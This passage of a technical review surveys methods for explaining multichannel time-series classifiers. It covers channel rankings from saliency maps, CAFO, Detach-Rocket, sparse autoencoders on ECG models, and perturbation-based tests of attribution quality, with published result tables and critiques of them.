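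They also tested removing single units. For left bundle branch block, removing the most important unit lowered the score by 0.62 on the log-odds scale, while removing a random unit or one tied to a different condition left it unchanged. However, the score came from a linear formula applied to the average of the last layer's tokens. They chose the unit because it contributed most to that formula, so removing it had to lower the score by about that contribution. There were no later layers where other units could compensate. The test shows what the formula uses, but not how the network computed it.

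Another open problem is whether a second training run would find the same units. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six ECG models several times with different random starting points and paired the most similar units across runs. On a large hospital collection, the average cosine similarity of the pairs (1 means identical) was only 0.29 to 0.38, with CSFM lowest. Anyone who names a unit after a lead or a diagnosis should check that it reappears after retraining.

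Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, build the channels into the units themselves. They explain networks that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care records, with more than 130 channels of measurements. Leaving out missing measurements, the activity of unit $k$ at time $t$ is

$$a_{k,t}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_{k,i}\,(h_{t,i}\cdot d_k)+b_k\Big)$$

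where $h_{t,i}$ is the network's internal vector for channel $i$, $d_k$ is the direction that the unit looks for, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Most of the channel weights $w_{k,i}$ are zero, so each unit comes with a short list of channels. Each unit also has a few time windows in which it can be active.

To test the method, they replaced each of the highest-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest other value of the same measurement and recorded how much the prediction changed. The table compares the method with temporal saliency rescaling, the strongest of the older methods on all five networks. Higher scores are better.

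| Network | Units with channel weights | Temporal saliency rescaling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Discrete transformer, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

The method did best on four networks and failed on STraTS. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to how STraTS averages its internal vectors, which does not preserve channel-specific information. When they removed the sparse channel weights from the units, the scores fell by between 58% and 75%, while removing the time windows made little difference. The units were also fairly stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.735 after retraining, although Yeo and colleagues may match units differently from Duan and Qiu.

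The channel weights still refer to positions inside the network. If attention has already moved information between these positions, a unit with a high weight on blood pressure may be responding partly to heart rate. The replacement test partly protects against this error because it changes the original measurements, but it scores the whole ranking, not any single unit's channel list.

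## Adding up an explanation into a ranking of channels

A saliency map explains one recording. Someone who wants to know which sensors to keep, or which ones a classifier depends on overall, needs a single score per channel for a whole dataset. The list of sensors that distinguish novice surgeons, discussed above, is a ranking of this kind. The usual formula, which Serramazza and colleagues used in 2024, averages the maps over the $L$ time points and over $n$ recordings:

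$$r_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}A^{(m)}_{i,t}$$

Here $A^{(m)}$ is the map for recording $m$, and sorting the channels by $r_i$ gives the ranking. Small changes to this formula can change which channel ranks first.

### Averaging over time

The next table shows a map for one recording with three channels and four time steps, followed by three ways of reducing each row to one number.

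| Channel | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean | Mean absolute value | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $b$ | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 7 |

Each rule ranks a different channel first. With the plain mean it is $a$, which contributes steadily. With absolute values it is $b$, whose positive and negative contributions cancel in the plain mean. With the maximum it is $c$, which has one large peak.

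Signed values can also cancel across recordings. Suppose every map explains the score of class 1. A channel that separates two classes well raises this score in recordings of class 1 and lowers it in recordings of class 2, so its average may be close to zero. In a linear model with the dataset's means as replacement values, every channel averages to zero, because the attributions are proportional to distances from the mean, and these distances average to zero over the dataset. Explaining the score of each recording's predicted class avoids much of the cancellation.

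Taking absolute values prevents attributions from cancelling, but it also counts noise as importance. Suppose lead V1 of the example ECG contains a decisive event of 9 points, each with an attribution of 1, and zeros elsewhere. Its mean absolute value over 450 points is 0.02. A lead with only noise, whose attributions alternate between 0.03 and −0.03, scores 0.03 and ranks above V1. Using the maximum instead would put V1 far ahead (1 against 0.03), but a single outlier could do the same for any lead. Averaging only the highest 2% of absolute values in each lead is a compromise that also gives 1 and 0.03 here. Replacing a whole channel at once avoids averaging over time, because it gives the channel a single attribution per recording.

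Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, rank the channels twice, once by signed averages and once by absolute averages. They cut each ranking where the scores level off and keep only the channels that remain in both. This removes channels whose role changes from one recording to another, which can include a channel that supports one class and counts against another.

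### Averaging over recordings and classes

In the next example, recordings 1 to 3 belong to a common class and recording 4 to a rare one. Each entry is one channel's mean absolute attribution in one recording.

| Channel | Rec. 1 | Rec. 2 | Rec. 3 | Rec. 4 (rare) | Mean | Mean after scaling | Mean of class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.50 | 0.31 | 2.33 |
| $b$ | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.46 | 2.17 |
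| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.23 | 4.50 |

The plain mean ranks $a$ first only because of recording 1, where all the attributions are large. Scaling divides each recording's scores by their total, so that every recording counts equally, and $b$ moves to the top. But scaling also gives full weight to recordings whose attributions were tiny and mostly noise. Averaging within each class and then across classes puts $c$ first, because the rare class then counts as much as the common one.

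A patient with a rare condition is poorly served by a ranking that reflects mostly healthy recordings, so separate rankings for each class are often more useful. Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *CAFO*, compare a channel's average score in class $c$ with its average in the other classes:

$$R_{c,i}=\bar a_{c,i}-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\bar a_{k,i}$$

where $\bar a_{c,i}$ is the average score of channel $i$ over the recordings of class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. For the rare class in the example, channels $a$, $b$ and $c$ score −4.67, −2.33 and 9. The formula works with any attribution method. But a channel that matters equally to all classes scores zero for each of them, so the relative scores need the overall ranking beside them.

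In *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation*, Lo, Morvan and colleagues (2026) select channels separately for each class, train MiniRocket on each selection and combine the results. They report that this can raise accuracy, particularly when there are many channels.

### Two copies of one signal

Duplicate channels distort the ranking under any average. Suppose signal $p$ contributes 6 points to a classifier's score and signal $q$ contributes 4. If a second sensor also records $p$ and the classifier averages the two copies, each copy gets 3 points of credit and $q$ moves to first place. An engineer who kept only the top-ranked channel would then lose the stronger signal.

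The opposite mistake is also possible. If $p$ contributes 10 points, its two copies get 5 each and both rank above $q$. Selecting the top two channels would then keep both copies and drop $q$, although the second copy adds nothing. Sorting single channels by score cannot avoid both mistakes, because a channel's score does not show what the other channels already supply. Ranking groups of correlated channels and then choosing one channel from each group avoids both.

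### Related, useful and used

People use channel rankings to answer three easily confused questions: whether a channel is statistically related to the thing being predicted, whether it would help a newly trained model, and whether the existing model uses it.

The answers differ for the two correlated sensors from earlier, where the model uses only sensor 1. Sensor 2 is related to the output because its readings follow those of sensor 1. It would help a new model that had no access to sensor 1, but would add nothing to one that did. The existing model does not use it. A channel can also be useful without being related to the label by itself. If the label depends on whether exactly one of two channels is on, each channel alone may predict nothing, but the two together determine the label.

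In September 2026, Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, measured all three properties on the same data. Their models forecast the future of one channel, the target $i$, from its own past and that of the other channels. For every other channel $j$ that they tested, they measured the following:

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Is $j$ related to $i$? | The size of the correlation between $j$ now and $i$ a given number of steps later |
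| Is $j$ useful? | How much the error of a simple linear model falls when it receives $j$'s past as well as $i$'s |
| Does the network use $j$? | How much a trained network's error rises when $j$'s past comes from a different period |

With $L_i$ as the forecasting error for the target, the last two measurements are

$$\text{useful}=100\,\frac{L_i(\text{without }j)-L_i(\text{with }j)}{L_i(\text{without }j)},\qquad \text{used}=100\,\frac{L_i(j\text{ swapped})-L_i(\text{original})}{L_i(\text{original})}$$

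The first compares two trained models, and the second two runs of the same model. As in CoMTE, the swapped-in history is real but no longer matches the other channels.

Choi and colleagues compared the rankings for iTransformer on 737 pairs of channels. Neither the usefulness ranking nor the ranking by statistical correlation predicted which channels the network relied on. Their median rank correlations with what the network used were −0.125 and 0.022, respectively, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones.

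The network did use the other channels, since swapping all of them at once raised its error by 15.8% on average. In one test on the electricity consumption of 321 customers, swapping all the other channels raised the error at the last forecast step by 53.3%, but swapping a single channel raised it by only 0.029% on average. The network probably drew on many channels that could substitute for one another. In that case, swapping one channel at a time produces tiny scores whose order means little.

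Different networks also relied on different channels. Choi and colleagues compared iTransformer with two other forecasting networks, TimesNet and TimeMixer, using the same 393 pairs and the same swaps. The median correlations between the networks' rankings were −0.09, −0.01 and 0.10. Measurement noise does not seem to explain this, at least for TimeMixer. When Choi and colleagues repeated the measurement with different halves of the swaps, TimeMixer's rankings had a reliability of 0.89 to 0.95. So a ranking of the channels one network uses may not hold for another network trained on the same data.

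They also tested whether a channel selection that helps one model helps another. Choosing channels separately for each forecast length, instead of once for all lengths, lowered the linear model's error in 21 of 32 cases, by 5.2% on average. When they limited iTransformer's attention to those channels, the average gain was only 0.2%.

This evidence comes from forecasting, where the target's own past predicts much of its future. A classifier has no such channel, so the three answers may agree more or less than they do here. The measure of usefulness is also narrow, because the linear model uses only four summary numbers per channel and adds one channel at a time. This could explain part of its difference from iTransformer, but not the differences among the three networks.

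### Fifty body-position channels cut to eight

The best-known test of an explanation-based ranking in classification uses videos of the military press, in which a person lifts a barbell overhead. Software tracked 25 body parts in recordings of 56 people and produced 50 channels, the horizontal and vertical position of each part. The classifier must tell correct repetitions from three kinds of mistake: asymmetrical lifts, reduced range and an arched back. No person appears in both the training and the test set.

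Serramazza and colleagues trained ConvTran on all 50 channels and explained it with Shapley sampling and with ablation, using ten chunks per channel. After they averaged the maps, the same eight channels ranked highest under both methods, in slightly different orders. Ablation took about a minute. They then trained five classifiers from scratch on each of four sets of channels: these eight, eight that experts had recommended, 14 chosen by a method called ECP, and all 50. ECP keeps the channels in which the average recordings of different classes lie furthest apart, so it doesn't require explaining a classifier first. The table shows test accuracy.

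| Channels chosen by | Number | dResNet | ResNet | ConvTran | MiniRocket | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 8 | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| Experts | 8 | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.831 |
| ECP | 14 | 0.573 | 0.650 | 0.808 | 0.791 | 0.836 |
| No selection | 50 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.823 |

Selecting channels clearly helped only the two ResNets, which gained between 13 and 28 percentage points, although Serramazza and colleagues conclude that it benefits all the classifiers. ConvTran supplied the explanation, but its accuracy fell from 0.831 to 0.828 with the channels selected from it, a difference of about two of the 595 test repetitions. MiniRocket gained half a point with the explanation's channels and lost almost four points with the experts'. An accuracy near 0.83 has a standard error of about 1.5 points in a test set of this size,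 so several of these differences could be due to chance.

The figures are also too optimistic, because Serramazza and colleagues trained each classifier five times and reported only the best accuracy. This favours classifiers whose results vary a lot from run to run.

The two sets of eight share only three channels, the heights of both elbows and of the right wrist. The experts' set also contains the heights of the left wrist and of both shoulders and hips. The set from the explanation also contains the horizontal positions of both elbows, the height of the left knee, and the horizontal positions of the right ankle and heel. The accuracies differ by at most about four points, and neither set is consistently better. The likely reason is redundancy, since body parts move together. Kathirgamanathan and Cunningham (2021), in *A Feature Selection Method for Multi-Dimension Time-Series Data*, note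 that data from wearable sensors and video are highly redundant, so a few channels are often enough for good accuracy. The experiment did not include a random set of eight channels, which would have shown how much the choice mattered.

The experiment retrained every classifier on the selected channels, so it tests whether those channels are useful rather than whether the original ConvTran relied on them. If a classifier reads only one of two identical channels, removing that channel and retraining on the other loses no accuracy, even though the original classifier depended entirely on the removed channel. Testing reliance requires changing the original classifier's input channels without retraining it.

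### A later test with average results

In their 2026 paper, Serramazza and colleagues repeated the selection with three runs per classifier and reported the mean. This time they explained Hydra, which is fast to train, and used the selected channels to train three slower classifiers. Some results for the military press:

| Channels chosen by | Number | ConvTran | InceptionTime | MultiRocket-Hydra |
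|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation with zeros | 7 | 0.733 | 0.604 | 0.807 |
| ECP | 25 | 0.638 | 0.665 | 0.833 |
| Random | 4 | 0.509 | 0.545 | 0.648 |
| No selection | 50 | 0.538 | 0.661 | 0.700 |

ConvTran now gains almost 20 points, but from a starting accuracy of 0.538 instead of 0.831. This difference in starting accuracy is larger than any gain from selecting channels. It probably reflects the change from best to average results and different preprocessing and training settings. InceptionTime did worse with the selected channels than with all 50.

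Over four real datasets and three classifiers, average accuracy was 0.692 with the most accurate explanation-based selection, 0.697 with ECP, a simple comparison of class averages, and 0.665 with the full data. The explanation-based selection was therefore no more accurate than ECP, but it kept fewer channels, on average 18% compared with 35%.

A synthetic test shows where an explanation can select channels better than ECP. The test enlarges the earlier task, in which the label depends on the sum of two frequencies, to 40 channels, only 20 of which can contain the two waves. ECP kept 12 of the 20 informative channels and 17 of the 20 uninformative ones, probably because waves at random places in random channels barely change a class average. Ablation kept 19 informative channels and no others when it replaced each channel with an average recording, but only four channels when it used zeros.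 Shapley sampling found nine with the average recording and two with zeros. With the same classifier and formula, the selection can therefore depend heavily on the replacement values. The average recording is not always the better choice, since zeros worked better for ConvTran on the military press.

### CAFO: attention at the input

Some methods compute a score for each channel directly instead of averaging maps. CAFO, by Kim and colleagues, places an attention step in front of an image network. It first turns every channel into a recurrence plot, a black-and-white image in which the pixel in row $s$ and column $t$ is white if the channel has similar values at times $s$ and $t$. Small filters process each image separately and produce a weight between 0 and 1. CAFO multiplies the image by this weight before passing it to the network. A channel's overall score is its average weight over all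 recordings.

These weights don't measure how much each channel contributes, because a later layer can undo them. A channel multiplied by 0.1 and then by 10 has the same effect as one left alone. The images also leave out the size and direction of a signal's swings. Two values count as similar if they differ by less than 10% of the largest difference, so doubling a signal or turning it upside down does not change its image. A sensor that distinguishes the classes only by the size of its swings would therefore look useless.

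CAFO adds a penalty during training to spread the scores apart. It arranges the average weights in a table $\bar A$ with one row per class and one column per channel, and factors the table as $\bar A=QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and $R$ has zeros below its diagonal. The penalty is $\sum_{i<j}|R_{ij}|$. If two copies of one signal both have the column $v$, the penalty is $R_{12}=\|v\|$. Shrinking the second copy's weights reduces it, but shrinking the first copy's weights does not. The published formula therefore favours channels earlier in the list, so it is worth retraining with the channels in a different order.

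Kim and colleagues tested the rankings by removing channels and retraining, which again measures usefulness. On data from a smart insole with 14 sensors, accuracy in recognising activities was 94% with the top three sensors, 95% with all 14 and 71% with the bottom three. They also removed the channels one by one, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. CAFO had the largest area for three of the four networks on the insole data. On armband data with six channels, another method did better for every network.

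Their most useful finding may be that such rankings are unstable. They trained each network five times on different parts of the data and compared the resulting rankings. For a ResNet on the insole data, the average rank correlation was 0.58 with CAFO, 0.13 with Shapley sampling and −0.01 with ablation. With the last two methods, rankings from different training runs were almost unrelated. Anyone who plans to remove sensors should train several times and see which channels stay near the top.

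### Detach-Rocket: counting the kernels that survive

MiniRocket has no usable gradients, but its final step is a linear classifier with one weight per kernel. Solana, Fransén and Uribarri (2024), in *Classification of Raw MEG/EEG Data with Detach-Rocket Ensemble*, use these weights to rank the channels. They train the classifier, drop the kernels with the smallest weights, and repeat until only a few percent remain. If $K$ is the set of surviving kernels, and kernel $k$ has weight $\theta_k$ and covers $n_k$ channels, the score of channel $i$ is

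$$r_i\propto\sum_{k\in K,\;k\text{ covers }i}\frac{|\theta_k|}{n_k}$$

If one kernel covers $a$ and $b$ with a weight of 6 and another covers only $a$ with a weight of 2, then $a$ scores 3 + 2 = 5 and $b$ scores 3. Channel $b$ gets its 3 points even if the first kernel responds only to $a$. Since MiniRocket combines channels at random, such errors partly average out over many kernels. Solana and colleagues also train 25 models and take the median score for each channel.

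They tested this on synthetic recordings with two informative channels and two uninformative ones. As they gradually moved the information from one informative channel to the other, the scores shifted with it. The uninformative channels still received some credit.

The task was to tell from brain recordings with 306 magnetic sensors whether a person was looking at a face or a scrambled face. The classifier was 64.3% accurate and took 264 minutes to train, while MiniRocket was 59.7% accurate and took about nine minutes. The highest-ranked sensors lay over the right side of the visual cortex, where an earlier study had found the largest differences between the two conditions. This agreement is encouraging, but it can't confirm which sensors the classifier uses, because the earlier study measured which brain regions are related to the task.

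Unlike CAFO, this method needs no image encoding, and computing the scores takes almost no computation once training is finished. But the scores describe the pruned ensemble and don't explain the result for a single recording. Duplicate channels remain a problem because the linear classifier tends to spread its weights over features that carry the same information.

### Channel influence: which channels shape the training

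Wang, Xie and Chen (2024), in *Channel-Wise Influence*, ask how much a training step on one channel would reduce the model's error on another. Their estimate multiplies two gradients with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\text{influence}(i,j)=\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(c_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(c_j)$$

where $L(c_i)$ is the error on channel $i$ and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. If the gradients point the same way, learning from $i$ also helps with $j$. The formula requires a separate error for each channel. Forecasting models have one, and so do anomaly detectors that predict or reconstruct every channel. A classifier has a single error for the whole recording, so the method does not carry over directly, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on classification.

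Their results still contain a warning for anyone who selects channels from the top of a list. They ranked 321 electricity channels by each channel's influence on itself, trained iTransformer on 5% of them and measured its forecasting error on all 321:

| Channels used for training | Error |
|---|---|
| The most influential 5% | 0.360 |
| A random 5% | 0.205 |
| 5% at regular intervals along the ranking | 0.187 |
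| All | 0.148 |

Choosing the channels at the top of the ranking was by far the worst option. Wang and colleagues explain that channels picked at regular intervals along the ranking cover a wider range of patterns. The score may also contribute to the poor result, because a channel's influence on itself is $\eta$ times the squared length of its gradient, which tends to be large when the model fits that channel badly. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues use high values of this score to detect anomalies.

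## Testing whether the explanation is right

The two main ways to test a saliency map are to compare it with a ground-truth map and to run a perturbation test. Both rest on assumptions that can fail, and the two tests sometimes give conflicting results.

### What the two tests assume

Researchers usually compare an attribution map with the ground-truth map using average precision, as in the chunking experiment, or the area under the ROC curve. The ROC area is the probability that a random planted cell has a higher attribution than a random empty one, with ties counting as half. This area is 0.5 for a random map.

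With several channels, a high ROC area is easy to misread because a map can reach it without distinguishing between the channels. The eight-channel task in which the label depends on the sum of two frequencies has 200 planted cells out of 4,000. Suppose a map marks the right 100 time steps in all eight channels. It ranks 600 empty cells as high as the planted ones and the other 3,200 below them. Ties count as half, so its ROC area is (3,200 + 300)/3,800 = 0.92. Its average precision is 0.25, the most a map can reach if it gives every channel the same scores, so a higher value shows that a map separates the channels at least partly.

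The comparison also assumes that the classifier uses all the planted cells and nothing else. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, criticise the 2020 benchmark of Ismail and colleagues for this assumption, but it can also fail on their own two-frequency task. Each frequency is a whole number from 10 to 50, and the label depends on whether the sum is at least 60. If one wave has a frequency of 50, the sum is at least 60 whatever the frequency of the other. A classifier could therefore ignore the other wave in that recording, even though the ground-truth map marks both.

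The perturbation test needs no planted signal, but it assumes that the score falls because the corruption removed information. The score may instead fall only because the corrupted recording looks unlike anything in the training data. One remedy is to corrupt the training data in the same way and retrain the network. Turbé and colleagues reject this because the retrained network may use different cells from the original.

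### InterpretTime

Turbé and colleagues instead train the network on data corrupted with the same kind of noise that the perturbation test uses. Their framework, InterpretTime, replaces a random share of each training batch, between 0 and 80%, with noise that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in blocks of one to seven time steps.

The test considers only cells with positive attributions. It corrupts the top 5% of them, then 15%, 25% and so on up to 100%, and records the relative drop in the predicted probability $S$ each time:

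$$\tilde S=\frac{S(X)-S(\bar X)}{S(X)}$$

where $\bar X$ is the corrupted recording. The main score is the area under the curve of this drop, plotted against the share of all cells corrupted. If only some cells have positive attributions, the curve continues as a flat line to 100%. Suppose a method gives positive attributions to 10% of the cells and corrupting them all produces a drop of 0.9. If the drop grows evenly, the area is 0.045 for the rise and 0.81 for the flat part, or 0.855 in total. A random map whose drop grows evenly to 0.9 over all the cells gets 0.45.

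A second score also rewards a method for ranking unimportant cells last. With $T$ as the area when the highest-ranked cells go first and $B$ as the area when the lowest-ranked go first, it is

$$F=\frac{T\,(1-B)}{T+(1-B)}$$

Turbé and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but the formula gives half of one, so a perfect score is 0.5.

The experiments tested six attribution methods on three networks and three datasets. The two-frequency data had six channels in this version, and up to four of them contained a square wave as a distraction. The ECG data had 12 leads, each reduced to a single average heartbeat, and the task was to detect right bundle branch block. The third dataset, FordA, had only one channel. The table shows the main score on the two multichannel datasets.

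| Method | Two-frequency: LSTM | CNN | Transformer | ECG: LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

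With FordA included, Shapley sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to random subsets of the inputs, always performed close to random.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the sizes of the attributions were right. If the top cells hold 30% of the positive attribution, corrupting them should cause 30% of the total drop. No method followed this rule, so they advise reading the attributions mainly as a ranking. A cell with an attribution of 0.1 probably matters more than one with 0.05, but not necessarily twice as much.

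On the ECGs, the Shapley map marked a compact region that matches one of the signs cardiologists look for. It also indicated that the network relied almost entirely on one lead, although doctors also use criteria from other leads. This reliance is useful to know about before a hospital uses such a network, but the evidence for it is the map itself. Replacing each lead in turn would test it directly and take only 12 runs per recording.

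Training with noise has drawbacks. The test can't be used on a classifier that was already trained without it. A network trained on inputs with up to 80% noise probably also learns to rely on more cells, so the results may not apply to an ordinary network. The test can also still produce unfamiliar inputs, because it can wipe out an entire 100-step wave, which random blocks of at most seven steps will rarely do in training.

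### The test without noise training

In their 2024 study, Serramazza and colleagues repeated the test on ordinary classifiers, using the eight-channel version of the two-frequency task. As the share of standard noise grew, all four classifiers eventually assigned every recording to the same class. The methods scored about the same as random maps. On dResNet, the best method and the random map both scored 0.416. On ConvTran, ablation scored highest, at 0.463, and the random map scored 0.444.

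They then tried six kinds of replacement value: standard noise, zeros, two averages, and two kinds of noise matched to the data. They discarded any kind for which a method's score did not beat the random map's by at least 15%. On the two-frequency data, this left zeros and the two averages, and a clear ranking appeared. Ablation on ConvTran now scored 0.619, against 0.433 for the random map.

Two things weaken this result. The signals are waves around zero, so replacing values with zeros is probably nearly the same as replacing them with the averages, and agreement between the two adds little evidence. The 15% rule also removes the cases in which the methods do no better than chance, so the average over the remaining cases is bound to look favourable.

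On the military press data, which explanation method scored best depended on what replaced the original values. The next table shows perturbation scores for ConvTran with 15 chunks per channel. "Local" noise has the mean and spread of the same channel at the same time step, and "global" noise has the mean and spread of the whole dataset.

| Method | Standard noise | Local noise | Global noise |
|---|---|---|---|
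| Shapley sampling | **0.871** | 0.549 | 0.674 |
| Ablation | 0.776 | 0.608 | **0.699** |
| Permutation | 0.653 | **0.654** | 0.633 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.681 | 0.484 | 0.656 |
| Random | 0.522 | 0.289 | 0.565 |

Shapley sampling has a large lead with standard noise but comes third with local noise. For this dataset, Serramazza and colleagues leave out global noise and average over the remaining kinds of replacement. They call the question of which replacement to use an open problem. Averaging makes the ranking less arbitrary, but reporting only the average hides the disagreement between standard and local noise.

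They could not reproduce the original results either. Gradient SHAP had scored 0.943 on Turbé and colleagues' transformer, level with Shapley sampling, but it scored 0.435 on ConvTran, level with a random map. The two experiments differ in network, training, number of channels and replacement values, so it is unclear which difference caused the change.

### When the two tests disagree

Because the signal in the two-frequency task is known, Serramazza and colleagues could apply both tests to the same maps. The results for dResNet, with one attribution per cell, were as follows:

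| Method | Average precision | ROC area | Perturbation score | Second score, $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dCAM | **0.396** | **0.914** | 0.393 | **0.273** |
| Ablation | 0.154 | 0.613 | **0.667** | 0.259 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.131 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.169 |
| Permutation | 0.127 | 0.637 | 0.511 | 0.239 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.051 | 0.501 | 0.381 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.500 | 0.391 | 0.150 |

dCAM is by far the best method on average precision, but it is no better than random on the main perturbation score, where ablation does far better. The two scores agree more closely on ConvTran and ResNet than on dResNet. Their rank correlation, calculated from the published figures, is 0.83 across nine methods on ConvTran and 0.75 on ResNet, but 0.30 across the five methods on dResNet.

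One likely cause is that ablation and the perturbation test do almost the same thing, since both replace cells and measure how far the score falls. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Don't Get Me Wrong* that such tests favour the attribution method most similar to the test itself. A high score for ablation is therefore partly a result of this similarity.

The sign of the attributions may also matter, since both tests ignore negative ones. Suppose a classifier adds the frequencies of the two waves, which are 50 and 12. Compared with the average frequency of 30, the first wave contributes +20 towards the label "at least 60" and the second contributes −18. The average precision test sets negative values to zero, so a correct signed map loses the second wave and can score at most about 0.53 on this recording. The perturbation test gives the same map an advantage, because it removes the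 evidence for the label and leaves the evidence against it. dCAM does not separate channels that support a class from those that oppose it, so it avoids the penalty in the first test but misses the advantage in the second.

Another possible reason is that dCAM averages the network's responses over many orders of the channels, while the perturbation test uses only the original order. The network may also need only part of a 100-point wave to detect its frequency, so corrupting the cells that dCAM ranks first may not remove enough of the wave. dCAM comes first on the second score, which suggests that it is good at identifying cells that don't matter.

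No experiment has separated these causes. The safest conclusion for choosing a method is that dCAM is better at locating the planted signal, while ablation is better at finding cells whose replacement changes the output. dCAM's average precision of 0.396 shows that it separates the channels to some extent. Its ROC area of 0.914 isn't evidence of this, because a map with no information about channels could reach 0.92.

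### Scores that depend on the class

An average over all recordings can hide a test that works for only one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested this with four one-channel datasets, two networks and five attribution methods. They took 300 recordings per class and corrupted each one in steps, up to half its length, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. Their score is the average gap between the two curves:

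$$DS=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{low}}-q_i^{\text{high}}\big)$$

Here $q_i^{\text{high}}$ is the probability of the predicted class after $i$ steps that corrupt the highest-ranked points first, and $q_i^{\text{low}}$ is the probability when the lowest-ranked points are corrupted first. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the ranking made no difference.

They also introduced a version that subtracts half the gap between the classes' average scores. With two classes of equal size, the result is the average score of the worse class, so readers can calculate the better class's average from the published figures. The table shows these scores for occlusion, a form of ablation.

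| Dataset, network and replacement | Mean | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime, zeros | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, InceptionTime, zeros | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer, ResNet, local average | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |
| Wafer, ResNet, noise | −0.164 | −0.367 | 0.039 |

On FordA, the entire score comes from one class. For the other class, corrupting the highest-ranked points has no more effect than corrupting the lowest-ranked ones. The two Wafer rows use the same maps of the same network, but the maps appear good with one replacement and worse than random with the other.

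Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers associate certain replacement values with a class. If a fault detector treats flat stretches as normal, replacing parts of a normal recording with zeros can't change its classification to faulty, whichever parts the map highlights. The same problem seems to have occurred in the multichannel re-test, where standard noise caused the classifier to assign every recording to one class. Predictions for recordings already in that class could change very little.

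In their follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested whether the maps themselves are worse for some classes. They inserted one of four patterns (a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend) into 150 time steps of noise. The classes differed only in the pattern's height (1 or 2) or only in its length (30 or 60 steps). This gave eight single-channel datasets.

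On seven of the eight, the maps located the pattern better in the class with the higher or longer version. So part of the class effect does not come from the perturbation test. But the class that scored better often differed between the two tests, and their scores were only weakly correlated.

The ground truth is debatable here because both classes contain the pattern. A classifier can identify the weaker version from the absence of the stronger one, and no particular cell contains that evidence. When the lengths differed, the perturbation test also corrupted 30 steps for one class and 60 for the other, which could by itself produce a difference between the classes.

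Neither study includes multichannel data, so the size of the effect on such data is unknown. But the suspected cause doesn't depend on the number of channels, and reporting the scores separately for each class requires no extra runs.

### Does the dataset need time or several channels?

A dataset is a poor test of multichannel explanations if a classifier can solve it without using the order of the time points or more than one channel. The first check is to train a plain linear model that treats every cell as a separate column in a table and knows nothing about time. Serramazza and colleagues did this for four datasets:

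| Dataset | Channels | Linear model | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-frequency task | 8 | 0.519 | 0.967 |
| Jump | 3 | 0.743 | 0.966 |
| Military press | 8 | 0.571 | 0.844 |
| ECG | 12 | 0.949 | 0.967 |

On the ECG data, the linear model comes within two points of the best classifier. Always guessing the more common class would give only about 73%, so the model has learned something from the signals. It can do this well because each recording is an average heartbeat centred on its peak, so a given column always holds the same moment of the beat. Serramazza and colleagues consider the dataset too easy for comparing attribution methods. An explanation can still pick the wrong lead on it, but a good score is weak evidence that a method will work on signals whose patterns occur at different times.

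Serramazza and colleagues had found the same problem in 2023 in data from the 2020 benchmark's generator. They made three datasets with a planted block in a fixed place. A linear model classified all three perfectly, whereas ROCKET and dResNet made mistakes on two of them. The linear model's weights also ranked the planted cells perfectly. Serramazza and colleagues recommend against using these datasets.

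Moving the block around would help only partly. With 20 channels of 100 steps, a block of 100 cells and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the class raises or lowers the sum of all cells by 100, while the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only 45. A classifier could identify the class about 99% of the time from the sum alone, without any information about time or channels.

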